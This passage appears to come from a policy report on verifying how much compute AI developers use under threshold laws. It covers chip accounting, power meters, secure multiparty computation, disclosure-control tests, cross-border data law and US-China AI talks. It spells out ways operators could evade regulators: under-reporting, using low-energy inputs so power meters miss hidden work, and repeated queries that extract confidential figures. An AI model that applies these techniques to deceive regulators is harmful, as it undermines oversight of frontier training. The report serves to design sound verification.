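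With signed meters, the regulator would have to trust the chip instead of the operator. If D's engineers extracted the key from a chip, they could sign any figure they liked. A meter also doesn't record who is paying for the work, so D could still credit Heron's compute to Osprey. D could also submit signed counts from only some of its chips, unless the regulator knew how many D had.

### Accounting for every chip

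If the regulator does know how many chips an operator has, it can use compute accounting to look for work the operator left out. Suppose D has 15,000 H100s, which provide 1,350,000 chip-days over 90 days. At 34 percent utilization, Heron's 15 units take about 516,000 chip-days and Kestrel's 20 units take about 688,000.

| Use of D's chips | True chip-days | Chip-days D declares |
|---|---|---|
| Heron | 516,000 | 172,000 |
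| Kestrel | 688,000 | 688,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 146,000 | 146,000 |
| Unexplained | 0 | 344,000 |
| Total | 1,350,000 | 1,350,000 |

Entering 5 instead of 15 leaves a quarter of D's chip time unexplained. The protocol could detect this while keeping D's figures hidden, by adding up D's declared uses and comparing the sum with its total chip time. To pass, D would have to declare the missing 344,000 chip-days as something else, such as idle time or work for Osprey. An inspector therefore has to verify the declared uses as well as add them up.

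The closer a reported total is to the threshold, the less time an operator can leave unverified. Heron's false total of 98 is 2 units below the threshold. At 50 percent utilization, D's chips could have done 2 units of hidden work in about 47,000 chip-days, or 3.5 percent of D's capacity. D's claimed idle time alone is three times that. Kestrel's total is 15 units below the threshold, so an inspector could rule out a hidden crossing with up to 351,000 chip-days unverified, or 26 percent of D's capacity. Any unverified time at the other operators counts toward the same limit. Compute accounting can therefore clear a developer well below the threshold much more easily than one just below it.

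It is hard to verify what the chips did. Re-running parts of the declared work requires computers that all sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call "a tall order". They also expect it to be difficult to classify work from outside signs such as power use when an operator is trying to disguise it. Baker and colleagues add that nobody has a reliable test for code and data designed to fool a partial re-run, or a good way to predict how fully a given job should use its chips.

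Scher and Thiergart, writing about rival states, note that physical inspections can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. A national regulator could send inspectors into D's data center without negotiating a treaty. Inspections would help the regulator count chips and see which ones were switched off, but it would still need to find out what the running chips were doing.

### What a power meter can rule out

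Power meters look promising for detecting false figures, because every operation uses energy and an inspector can attach a meter outside the chips, where the operator's software can't alter the reading. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work an operator could add to its declared work without the meter detecting it. They assumed that the meter was perfect and that the declared work had really run.

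However, the energy needed for one operation varies. On Nvidia's A100, it varied by a factor of 13.5 with the number format and by a factor of 1.9 with the numbers being multiplied. A cheating operator could do its declared work with numbers that take little energy to multiply, such as zeros, and use the energy it saved for hidden work. The meter would show the same total as for an honest run with numbers that take more energy.

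Two things limit the hidden work. The operator needs enough spare energy, and it needs enough free time on the chip. As a share of everything the chip could have done in the declared number format, the most that can escape the meter is

β = the smaller of h · (r₁ − r₀) / c + b and (1 − h) · γ

Here h is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. Each declared operation uses between r₀ and r₁ units of energy, and each hidden one uses at least c. The allowance b covers uncertainty about cooling and other overhead, and γ is how much faster the hidden work can run because it uses a simpler number format.

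With the measured values, (r₁ − r₀) / c is 2.14, b is 0.26 and γ is 2. The worst case comes when the declared work takes up 42 percent of capacity:

- Energy allows 0.42 × 2.14 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16.
- Free time allows 0.58 × 2 = 1.16.

The meter therefore can't rule out hidden work of up to 116 percent of the chip's declared-format capacity. That ceiling may be higher than any real operator could reach, because it assumes that everything favours the cheat at once. In a test on a real chip, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41 percent of capacity in a run that used the same energy as an honest one.

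A verifier that knows more can lower the ceiling. Each row of this table adds something to the rows above it:

| What the verifier knows | Most that can be hidden, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The power drawn and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it | 0.34 |
| That hidden work costs at least as much energy as the AI workloads tested | 0.071 |
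| That the chip was busy throughout, which narrows its overhead | 0.059 |

The 0.34 figure holds if the verifier's own hardware uses nearly the same energy as the operator's and the verifier knows the chip's clock speed. If the verifier doesn't know the clock speed, re-running the work hardly helps, and the ceiling stays near 1. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of checking the clock is ready to use, though an antenna next to the chips might detect it.

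Hidden training is somewhat easier to limit, because developers would probably not train a frontier model in the simplest number format. Ruling that format out lowers the ceiling from 1.16 to 0.66, and to 0.23 if the verifier can also re-run the declared work. This may not help with compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts, because finished models often run in simpler formats.

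These figures come from one model of chip, and Kimpson and colleagues offer no formula for a whole data center. They also read the energy from the chip's own counter, so a separate meter on the power cable would probably be less precise. At peak speed, D's 15,000 H100s could do about 115 units in 90 days. If the same shares applied there, the demonstrated trick would hide 47 units, and the lowest ceiling would allow almost 7 to be hidden. Heron needs to hide only 8 of its 108 units to escape the threshold, so a power meter could rule that out only under the best conditions in the table.

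### Whether hidden figures make lying easier

An official who receives the figures in confidence doesn't automatically notice that D's 5 is false. The official needs the same evidence as anyone else, such as the developer's version, the number of chips and the invoices. The servers can make many of these comparisons while the figures stay hidden and report only a mismatch. They could also flag an operator whose figure has dropped sharply since the previous quarter.

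However, hiding the figures does make lies harder to notice in one respect, because someone has to think of each test in advance. An official who could read the reports might notice that D's sales to Heron fell just as Heron approached the threshold, or that Osprey had the same address as a company Heron owned. The official could also reread old reports after receiving a tip.

False figures would be almost impossible to prove if the servers deleted their shares and nobody kept any other record. A whistleblower at operator D might say a year later that the true figure had been 15, but the regulator couldn't show that D had entered 5. If D had filed a cryptographic commitment to its figure, it would have to open the commitment, which would reveal the figure it entered, or refuse to. Commitments take very little computation, so any system that hides operators' figures should require them, and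 should also require operators to keep the underlying records for several years.

### When telling the truth is the best choice

A regulator would have less need to catch lies if operators had no reason to tell them. In *Non-cooperative computation*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005) work out when parties have no reason to lie in a simple case. Several parties each hold a private "yes" or "no". They report to a trusted center, truthfully or not, and the center announces an answer calculated from the reports. Each party most wants to learn the correct answer and, after that, wants the others not to learn it. Shoham and Tennenholtz compare the parties to biologists who have each decoded part of a genome. They all need the full sequence to publish, but each would prefer to be the only author.

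Truthful reporting is then every party's best choice, provided the others are truthful, unless the calculation has one of two flaws:

- It is reversible, meaning that some party can lie and still work out the correct answer. If the center announces whether the number of "yes" reports is odd or even, a party that lies simply reverses the announcement, and everyone else is misled.
- It is dominated, meaning that some party may hold a fact that settles the answer by itself. That party learns nothing from the center, so it loses nothing by lying.

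A majority vote among three parties has neither flaw, because a party that lies can make a close vote come out wrong and can't tell afterwards whether it did.

The proof covers only yes-or-no reports, but the same reasoning applies to operators' figures. If the servers announce the exact total to everyone, D can enter 5, hear 98 and add back the missing 10, while the other operators believe the total is 98. If the servers announce only "yes" or "no", D hears "no" after entering 5 and can't tell whether the true total is 80 or 108. An operator that wanted to know the answer would therefore have a reason to enter its true figure. D has no such reason under the EU's threshold of 10, because its own 15 already exceeds it.

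McGrew, Porter and Shoham later added two other motives, the wish to keep one's own figure private and to learn other people's. *Incentive Compatible Privacy-preserving Data Analysis* (Kantarcioglu and Jiang, 2013) uses the same approach to identify kinds of joint data analysis in which honesty is the best choice for everyone.

All of this depends on what the parties want, and operators may not care about the answer. The regulator needs it, and in many designs only the regulator would receive it. An operator allied with Heron wants the answer to be "no" even if that is wrong, and Heron has probably already told that operator the true total.

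Shoham and Tennenholtz also show that the center can correct a dominated calculation by paying the parties. If each party's fact gives some clue to the others', payments can make any yes-or-no calculation work. The payments can be tiny because the parties already want the correct answer. A reward would persuade Heron's ally to be honest only if it were worth more than everything Heron gains from a "no". A fine for false figures would cost the regulator much less.

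## What the answer reveals when few operators take part

Suppose every operator enters its true figure, nobody breaks the protocol, the servers never pool their shares, and everyone learns the exact total of 108. Operator B can subtract its own 31 and learn that A, C and D supplied 77 between them, so A's figure can't be more than 77. If B and C share their figures with each other, they can lower that limit to 53. If D joins them, they can work out that A's figure is exactly 38. Better cryptography can't prevent this, because the imaginary trusted party would have announced the same total.

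Output leakage of this kind is worst with two operators, since each can subtract its own figure and get the other's. Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, measured the leak for pay studies like Boston's. What matters in their analysis is the number of spectators, meaning contributors who are neither the target nor working with the attacker. If the attacker is equally unsure about everyone and its guesses follow a bell curve, the total reduces its uncertainty about one target by

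½ · log₂((n + 1) / n) bits

where n is the number of spectators. When B tries to work out A's figure, C and D are spectators and the loss is 0.29 bits, which narrows the spread of B's guesses by 18 percent. When B and C work together, only D is left, and the spread narrows by 29 percent. With no spectators, the attackers know the figure.

Those losses look mild, and the Boston researchers were satisfied with recommending at least five contributors. Baccarini and colleagues found that, with a realistic spread of salaries, five spectators keep the loss below 5 percent of the original uncertainty, and 24 are needed to reduce it to 1 percent.

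An attacker is rarely equally unsure about every operator. Suppose B can already guess A's figure with a typical error of 20 units, and the sum of C's and D's with a typical error of 5. Once B learns the total, its typical error for A falls to about 5. This exposes an operator much larger than the others, even if several others take part.

### The tests that statistical offices use

Statistical offices have the same problem when they publish totals such as the turnover of all mining companies in a region. *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook chapter from sdcTools, describes three common tests for whether a total is safe to publish.

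The simplest is a minimum count of contributors, usually three. The dominance rule rejects a total if the few largest contributors supply more than a set percentage of it. The p-percent rule considers what the second-largest contributor could work out by subtracting its own figure from the total and using the rest as an estimate of the largest. If X is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest figures, the total is unsafe when

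X − x₁ − x₂ < (p / 100) · x₁

meaning that the estimate is less than p percent too high. Merola (2018), in *Safety Rules in Statistical Disclosure Control for Tabular Data*, shows that the dominance rule, too, is a limit on how accurate such an estimate may be.

This table shows the test results for Heron and for Kestrel, which bought 5 units from A, 60 from B and 20 from D. The tests use a p of 10 and the corresponding limit of 91 percent for the two largest contributors.

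| Test | Heron (total 108) | Kestrel (total 85) |
|---|---|---|
| At least three contributors | 4, safe | 3, safe |
| Two largest supply at most 91 percent | 64 percent, safe | 94 percent, unsafe |
| Estimate of the largest is at least 10 percent too high | 103 percent, safe | 8 percent, unsafe |

Heron's total easily passes the p-percent rule, because B's estimate of A's figure, 77, is about twice the true one. The rule also has a version for contributors who work together. B and C's joint estimate of 53 is 39 percent too high, so the total is still safe. Kestrel's total has enough contributors, but D could subtract its own 20 and conclude that B supplied at most 65, when the true figure is 60.

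Heron's total would still have failed the old US antitrust test for surveys among competitors. The statistical tests limit how closely one firm can estimate another's figure, so a total that passes them can still reveal too much for competition authorities.

sdcTools advises against minimum counts much above three, because an office usually can't know how many contributors might pool their figures. If 99 of 100 companies are listed on the stock market and have to publish the relevant data, anyone can work out the figure of the last one. Operators could end up in the same position, since a developer that discloses most of its contracts makes the remaining one easier to work out.

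A statistical office can withhold an unsafe total, but a regulator can't withhold one that decides whether a law applies. If a developer bought 90 units from A and 12 from B, the total of 102 would fail all three tests, but the developer would have crossed the threshold. Withholding such totals would also let developers escape the law by concentrating their purchases.

Offices also keep the exact limits in their concentration rules secret. If B knew that Heron's total had passed a test with p at 10, it could lower its upper bound on A's figure from 77 to 70. But operators could hardly agree on a program without seeing the limits it applies.

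### How concentrated real totals would be

Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holding at about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. One H100 equivalent is the specified computing capacity of one H100 chip. The other holdings in this table come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), and the shares are based on an assumed world total of 20 million H100 equivalents.

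| Owner | H100 equivalents | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | about 2.5 million | 13% |
| Meta | 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | just over 1 million | 5% |

Meta has no cloud division, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. If a developer bought compute from the other four companies in proportion to their holdings, Google and Microsoft would supply 71 percent of it. The developer's total would be a little more concentrated than Heron's but would pass the same tests.

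Some AI developers have relied on only two or three main suppliers of compute. In April 2026, Epoch AI listed Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main sources, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's. If Google and Amazon had been Anthropic's only suppliers, each could have subtracted its own figure from an exact total to get the other's. If OpenAI had used only its three, any two could have pooled their figures to work out the third's.

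Anthropic has since added large suppliers. The two largest of the five account for 55 percent of the spending commitments in its prospectus, a share that would pass easily if compute were proportional to spending. When Google trains a model entirely in its own data centers, the total is Google's figure, so no protocol can hide that figure from whoever receives the total.

A total is therefore most likely to be safe when the developer buys from four or more companies of similar size. A regulator can't count on that, so it should avoid revealing exact totals to operators.

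### What a single "yes" gives away

If the servers use a secure comparison and announce only that Heron's total exceeds 100, B learns that the other operators supplied more than 69. B gets no upper limit on A's figure, and no lower limit either, because C and D could have supplied that whole amount.

A "no" can reveal more to a large supplier than to a small one. When the servers announce that Kestrel's total is not above 100, B can subtract its own 60 and conclude that the others supplied at most 40. D, with 20, can conclude that the others supplied at most 80. Both operators learn much less than they would from the exact total of 85.

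That advantage disappears if someone can keep asking about the same hidden total with different thresholds. Each well-chosen question halves the range of possible totals, so eight questions are enough to find any whole number from 0 to 255. For Heron they would go like this:

| Is the total more than | Answer | Totals still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 127? | No | 0–127 |
| 63? | Yes | 64–127 |
| 95? | Yes | 96–127 |
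| 111? | No | 96–111 |
| 103? | Yes | 104–111 |
| 107? | Yes | 108–111 |
| 109? | No | 108–109 |
| 108? | No | 108 |

An operator may be able to do the same without choosing the threshold. Baccarini and colleagues prove that when the exact total is revealed, an attacker gains nothing by changing its own entry, because it can subtract whatever it entered. But changing the entry can help when the answer is only yes or no. If B enters 23 for Heron instead of 31, the total is exactly 100 and the answer is "no". If B then enters 24, the answer is "yes", and B knows from the two answers that the others supplied 77. B could find that number in about seven runs by choosing its entries well, provided it saw every answer and the other operators' figures stayed the same.

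Repeating the calculation can also leak figures, even when everyone is honest. Suppose A, B and C together supply Heron with 31 units a month for three months, and D supplies 15 in the third month only. A regulator that sees the running total each month gets 31, 62 and 108, so the total rises by 31 in the second month and 46 in the third. If the regulator knows that D has just signed a contract with Heron, it can infer that D supplied about 15. If D later left, a similar drop in the monthly increase would expose its figure. The estimate is exact if the other operators' sales stay constant, and less reliable if they vary.

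Two totals that cover different groups of operators have the same effect, as when D is missing from one sum and included in the next. Baccarini and colleagues found that the worst case for a repeated study is when everyone except the target takes part again.

### What outsiders can already estimate

An attacker can also combine the answer with public information. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses the 1.9 gigawatts of power that OpenAI disclosed to estimate that the company had computing capacity equal to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A second estimate, based on reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion for the year, is 1.64 million, with a range of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

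Outsiders can sometimes estimate a single operator's part too. Epoch AI estimates that two Amazon campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, supplied Anthropic with 500,000 to 700,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Anthropic's total capacity at about 1.19 million, so the two campuses would account for roughly 42 to 59 percent of it, before counting any other chips Amazon rented to Anthropic. These estimates cover all of Anthropic's work, so they don't show how many operations went into one model. A rival would still learn a good deal about Amazon's business from them.

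An exact total would make outside estimates of data-center capacity much more precise. PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI* describes how Epoch AI makes such estimates for large data centers using satellite images and building permits. Epoch AI is 80 percent confident that the true figure is between 66 and 150 percent of its estimate, though it may not know who uses a site.

Suppose B had an equally good estimate of what C and D together supplied to Heron, and the estimate happened to match the true figure, 39. B would put their sum between about 26 and 59. Subtracting that range from 77 would place A between about 18 and 51, instead of between 0 and 77. If B had learned only that the total exceeded 100, it could conclude that A supplied more than about 10, but it could not set an upper limit on A's figure.

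Some of the information a protocol protects is therefore already partly public. This weakens the case for elaborate secrecy about the largest contracts, but it is also a reason not to give rivals an exact number that would remove their remaining doubt.

### Remedies and their costs

The most useful remedy is to fix the thresholds and the question dates in law. A running total can only rise, so monthly answers about one fixed threshold can change only once, from "no" to "yes". A year of monthly checks then has 13 possible outcomes. If a regulator could choose a new threshold each time, twelve answers could distinguish 4,096 different totals.

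Frequent checks still narrow down a developer's total when it crosses the threshold. If Heron uses 36 units a month, the first monthly "yes" means its total is between 100 and 136. With weekly checks, it would be between 100 and about 108. The regulator has to weigh this extra disclosure against the benefit of finding out sooner. If the regulator can demand the developer's records after a "yes" anyway, the added precision does little harm.

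Fixed questions also make it harder to follow up a tip. An official who suspects that a developer is hiding a few units can't test a threshold of 95 unless the law already lists it. The law could allow a small number of extra questions with a judge's approval, and the servers' hosts could refuse any comparison that wasn't on the list or approved by a judge. The hosts would also need to log every question so that each one counts toward the limit.

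Baccarini and colleagues also suggest replacing about half of the contributors between two studies to limit leaks from repetition. A regulator can't do this, because it needs every operator's figure each time. To keep the loss to 5 percent, they recommend at least eight contributors outside the attacker's control for a repeated study, compared with six for a single one.

Sending the answer only to the regulator adds almost no burden and prevents operators from subtracting their own figures from it or testing different entries to see how it changes. But operators might still infer the answer from what the regulator does next. For example, Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk.

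The regulator can also work out an operator's figure by subtraction. If it receives exact totals and an auditor gives it B's figure of 31, it knows that the others' figures add up to 77. After audits of B, C and D, it knows A's figure without having audited A. Auditors could avoid this by reporting whether an operator's entry matched its records and disclosing the figure only when it didn't.

A regulator can't create new suppliers for a developer, but it can also add contributors by requiring every large operator to take part and enter zero if it sold the developer nothing. With ten operators instead of four, B, C and D could no longer be sure that the remainder after subtracting their figures from the total belonged to A. This protection fails if they know from announced contracts that the other six sold nothing. The requirement also means six more companies have to run the software, and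 any one of them could delay the result.

A protocol could also add random noise to satisfy differential privacy, which requires the answer to look much the same whether or not any one contributor took part. Hiding A would require noise about as large as its 38 units, so the regulator could easily mistake a total of 108 for 70 or 146.

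## Operators and regulators in different countries

If all four of Heron's operators were in one country, an official bound to secrecy could order each of them to report its figure, then add the figures up without any cryptography. Suppose instead that A and B are in the United States, C is in the EU and D is in Japan. The US government can obtain 38 units from A and 31 from B, a total of 69. The EU can obtain 24 from C, and Japan 15 from D. No government can see that the total is above 100 unless the other two hand over their companies' sales figures.

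The case for joint computation is strongest here, because no official is acceptable to everyone. Governments also have their own reason to want an answer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that countries might refuse to regulate their own companies unless they can see that rivals do the same. But the main remedy for cheating is unavailable across borders, because no single authority can force A, C and D to finish the protocol or fine them for false figures.

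### Conflicting laws on handing over data

A government could simply order foreign operators to report, but other countries' laws may forbid them to obey.

Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a warrant or another valid order can demand data that an American cloud company controls, even if it is stored abroad. Congress passed the act after Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland. The act is for criminal investigations, so a compute regulator couldn't use it to collect routine reports. But if the EU's server ran on a machine rented from an American cloud company, a US court might be able to order that company to produce the operators' shares.

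China's Data Security Law works in the opposite direction. Under Article 36, nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval from the Chinese authorities. Fines can reach 5 million yuan, about $700,000, and the authorities can also suspend the company's business. If D were in Shanghai instead of Japan and received a US order to report its 15 units, it would have to break either US or Chinese law unless the Chinese authorities approved the disclosure.

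The EU has separate rules for personal and non-personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data to other countries. Under its Article 48, a foreign order justifies a transfer only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, or if the GDPR allows the transfer on another ground. An operator's figure for a corporate customer is not normally personal data, but Article 32 of the EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU if this would conflict with EU or national law. C could argue that its 24 units are a trade secret and that a US order to disclose them creates such a conflict.

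### Whether a secret share counts as data

In a joint computation, C would send other countries only random-looking shares of its figure. Whether these laws still apply depends on whether a share counts as data about Heron.

The EU's highest court considered a related question in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which handles failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español to comment on whether they should be compensated. It replaced the writers' names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that nobody had told them about this, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed.

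The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that data with the names replaced are not always personal data for everyone. They may not be personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people concerned. But the Single Resolution Board (SRB) had a duty to inform people when it collected their comments, and the court judged that duty from the SRB's position. Because the SRB could still link the comments to their writers, it had to tell the writers that Deloitte would receive them, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

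This reasoning favours secret shares, because a single share reveals nothing about A's figure, whereas Deloitte could read the comments. The argument is weaker if one company or government can obtain all the shares, so putting each server in a different country helps legally as well as technically. A would still have duties toward any people named in its records, such as a customer's directors or beneficial owners. Operators can avoid most of this problem by identifying customers with company codes and leaving individuals out of the protocol.

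However, the judgment concerns people, so it doesn't decide how to treat a company's trade secrets. It also doesn't bind China, where the Data Security Law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form. An official there could decide that a share counts as data. Even if the law didn't cover shares, the servers would eventually give a foreign regulator a result based partly on Chinese figures. An operator in China would be wise to get government approval before taking part, which would give the government a veto.

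### Reporting to the customer's own government

Heim and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for close allies, in which operators report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based. If Heron were a French company, A and B would report their 38 and 31 units to the authorities in Europe instead of to Washington. If C and D did the same, those authorities could add the four figures and get 108. The US could make this arrangement conditional on some exchange of information, so that it would still learn that Heron had crossed the threshold.

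Operators would need clear legal permission to send their reports abroad. Tax authorities avoid this problem by exchanging information between governments. Under the international standard for reporting bank accounts, a bank reports a foreign customer to its own tax authority, which passes the report to the customer's country. A compute agreement could work the same way, so that A would report only to the US government.

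Under either version, a foreign state receives firm-level figures, which is easier to accept between allies than between rivals. Both versions also leave gaps when a country stays out. If Japan did not join, the total would be 93 and Heron would appear to be below the threshold. Some governments may stay out to attract business through light regulation. Heim and colleagues compare this to Ireland's use of low taxes to attract multinational companies.

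For this reason they suggest a body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering, and consider allowing exports of advanced chips only to countries that join. They warn that export limits could hurt the American chip industry and would work only while the US and its allies kept their lead in making chips.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes another possibility, in which a developer would notify its host government or an international body before a large training run. Operators would check that notification before supplying the compute. If every operator sent its figures to the same international body, that body could be the trusted party that adds them up, but rival states would have to agree on who ran it.

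### Eurostat's design for computing across borders

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has worked with Cybernetica on JOCONDE (Joint On-demand COmputation with No Data Exchange), a permanent system for countries that want a joint result without exchanging data. Cybernetica also developed the software for the Estonian tax study. Statistical offices want to combine records from several countries and from private companies such as mobile-phone networks, but some record holders cannot or will not send their records to anyone else.

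*MPC-as-a-service system for official statistics* (Talviste, 2025) describes a system in which participating organisations first sign a machine-readable specification. It lists who supplies data, what the servers will calculate, which servers will do it, who receives the result and when each step must be finished. It can also include tests of the hidden inputs. The servers enforce the specification, so nobody can secretly add a calculation later.

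A participant can host one of the servers itself, which lets it halt the computation. Talviste recommends combining this with a protocol that stays secure even if most of the servers are malicious. In Eurostat's *JOCONDE*, the servers also run the protocol inside enclaves, so an intruder would have to break the hardware protection on several machines to read the data.

The project ended in March 2026 with a detailed specification and a small prototype. Cybernetica, the contractor, reports that future projects could build the working system from the specification. It also reports that a legal analysis found the design helpful for complying with EU data protection law, though this is Cybernetica's own summary.

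*National Statistics, Education and Transport* describes an earlier trial in which the statistical offices of the UK, the Netherlands, Italy and Canada compared their trade figures to check whether one country's recorded exports matched another's recorded imports. They first used figures already on a UN website. A similar test could compare D's sales to Heron with Heron's purchases from D when the two companies report to different governments.

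As in the Danish, Boston and Estonian projects, no participant had much reason to hide the answer. The members of JOCONDE's main network also share EU law and a common court, unlike the US, the EU and Japan.

### One server in each jurisdiction

For Heron's four operators, the US, the EU and Japan could each host a server and receive one share of every operator's figure. If recovering a figure takes all three shares, the US and Japan together can't learn operator C's figure of 24. Each country can still block the result, but allies may accept that to keep control of their companies' figures.

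The three governments would sign a specification like JOCONDE's before any operator sent a share. It might include these rules:

- Each operator enters its running total for every developer on a fixed list once a month.
- The servers test each total against 10, the EU's threshold, and send the answer to the European Commission.
- They test it against 100 and send the answer to the authorities in California and New York.
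- Nobody receives the total itself or any operator's figure.
- A new threshold or recipient needs the agreement of all three governments.

For Heron, both answers would be "yes". For Kestrel, with its 85 units, the Commission would receive a "yes" and the American states a "no". Japan would receive no answer unless it had its own threshold, and might ask for something else in return for hosting a server. Since the EU's law covers only models on its market, the servers should not send the Commission an answer about a developer that doesn't sell there.

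C's 24 units already exceed the EU threshold, so the Commission wouldn't need the protocol in Heron's case. The protocol would help the EU mainly when each operator on its territory had supplied little or no compute and the rest was supplied abroad.

The governments would also have to agree which country each operation belongs to. Suppose B is an American company that supplied 11 of its 31 units from a data center in Ireland. If the US asks for everything an American company supplies and the EU asks for everything supplied from its territory, B will report those 11 units twice, and Heron's total will be 119. If each government leaves those units for the other to count, the total will be 97 and the answer will be "no". A count based on where the chips are is easier to check than one based on the company's nationality, because inspectors can visit only sites in their own country.

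That rule leaves each country dependent on the others' inspectors. If D entered 5 instead of 15 and Japanese auditors missed it, American regulators would receive a false "no". Operators could file their commitments with all three governments so that D could not change its figure later, but only Japan could inspect D's books. The partners would need common audit standards and some way to review one another's work. The Financial Action Task Force conducts such reviews by having experts from some members assess others.

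### When each government works with its own companies

Rival governments are harder to accommodate than allies because each may act together with its companies. Heim and colleagues point to a 2017 law that requires Chinese companies to help the country's intelligence services when directed. They also note that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. A server's host in either country might be unable to refuse such an order.

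Suppose operators A and B belong to one bloc, Blue, and C and D to another, Green. Inside each bloc, the government, the operators and the servers' hosts pool everything they know. Blue then has a single figure of 69 and Green a single figure of 39, so the protocol has only two parties, however many countries take part. Adding more servers inside either bloc makes no difference, because the hosts in a bloc share all the data their servers receive.

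If both blocs learn the exact total of 108, Blue can subtract its own 69 to get Green's 39, and Green can likewise work out Blue's 69. The cryptography still hides how much of the 39 came from C and how much from D. The two governments could have exchanged their totals by letter, using commitments so that neither could see the other's number before choosing its own.

Other questions reveal less:

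| Question | Answer | What Blue learns about Green's figure | What Green learns about Blue's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the total? | 108 | Exactly 39 | Exactly 69 |
| Is the total more than 100? | Yes | More than 31 | More than 61 |
| Which bloc used more? | Blue | Less than 69 | More than 39 |
| Did either bloc use more than twice as much as the other? | No | Between 35 and 138 | Between 20 and 78 |
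| Did each bloc use at most 80? | Yes | At most 80 | At most 80 |

The three comparisons between the first and last rows need a joint computation, because neither figure alone determines the answer. The agreement would also have to limit how often anyone could request a comparison.

Blue might also get the answer and then switch off its server before Green gets it. A neutral country could host a third server, so that any two of the three could complete the protocol. But Blue and the neutral host could then together recover Green's figures, so Green would have to be sure that Blue could not bribe, hack or pressure the host.

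The agreement could also penalize stopping. Baker and colleagues note that under nuclear agreements, refusing to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation. Rival states may have no milder remedy, but under such a rule a genuine technical failure could cause a diplomatic crisis.

### Ceilings that each side proves alone

Setting a ceiling for each bloc avoids most of these difficulties because Green can prove that it is within a ceiling of 80 without a joint computation. Operators C and D publish commitments to 24 and 15. Anyone can combine these into a commitment to 39, then turn that into a commitment to 80 − 39, or 41. Green adds a zero-knowledge proof that this hidden number can be written with seven binary digits and so lies between 0 and 127. If Green's figure were above 80, the hidden number would be negative and fail this test, as a negative entry does in Prio. Blue checks the proof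 on its own computer and can't learn anything more by stopping early.

But separate ceilings don't limit the total very precisely. Blue's 69 and Green's 39 are both below 80, but they add up to 108, which is over 100. Ceilings of 60 and 40 would keep the total at or below 100, but they would also forbid Blue from using 69 even when Green used only 20. Separate ceilings suit an agreement that limits each side's compute better than they suit a law about one developer that buys from both.

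Whichever question they ask, each bloc has to trust that the other's inputs are accurate. Green could commit to 20 instead of its true figure of 39 and correctly prove that 20 is below the ceiling. An auditor from Blue would need Green's permission to see the records, and Green might consider even its total compute a military secret. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief warns that basic information about computing capacity can reveal other strategically important information.

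Harack (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *AI Verification* that the US and China could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty without revealing their secrets. He cites a demonstration in which OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the developer Anthropic inspected a program together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation. He thinks existing enclaves are probably good enough for commercial work, but wouldn't rely on them against a determined attack by a great power.

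For the most sensitive data, Harack proposes a neutral data center that both sides guard. Green could bring C's and D's usage records there, and the earlier commitments would show whether these were the original records. Software that both sides had inspected would check that the records add up to 39 and release only that result. This would make it harder to give a false total for declared chips, but it would not detect a data center Green had never declared.

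### What governments had agreed by late 2026

The US and China are the most likely members of two such blocs. China signed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). The two governments have also begun to talk about AI. In May, Beijing confirmed that they would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

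After President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September, the White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also planned to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.

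The US and Chinese presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

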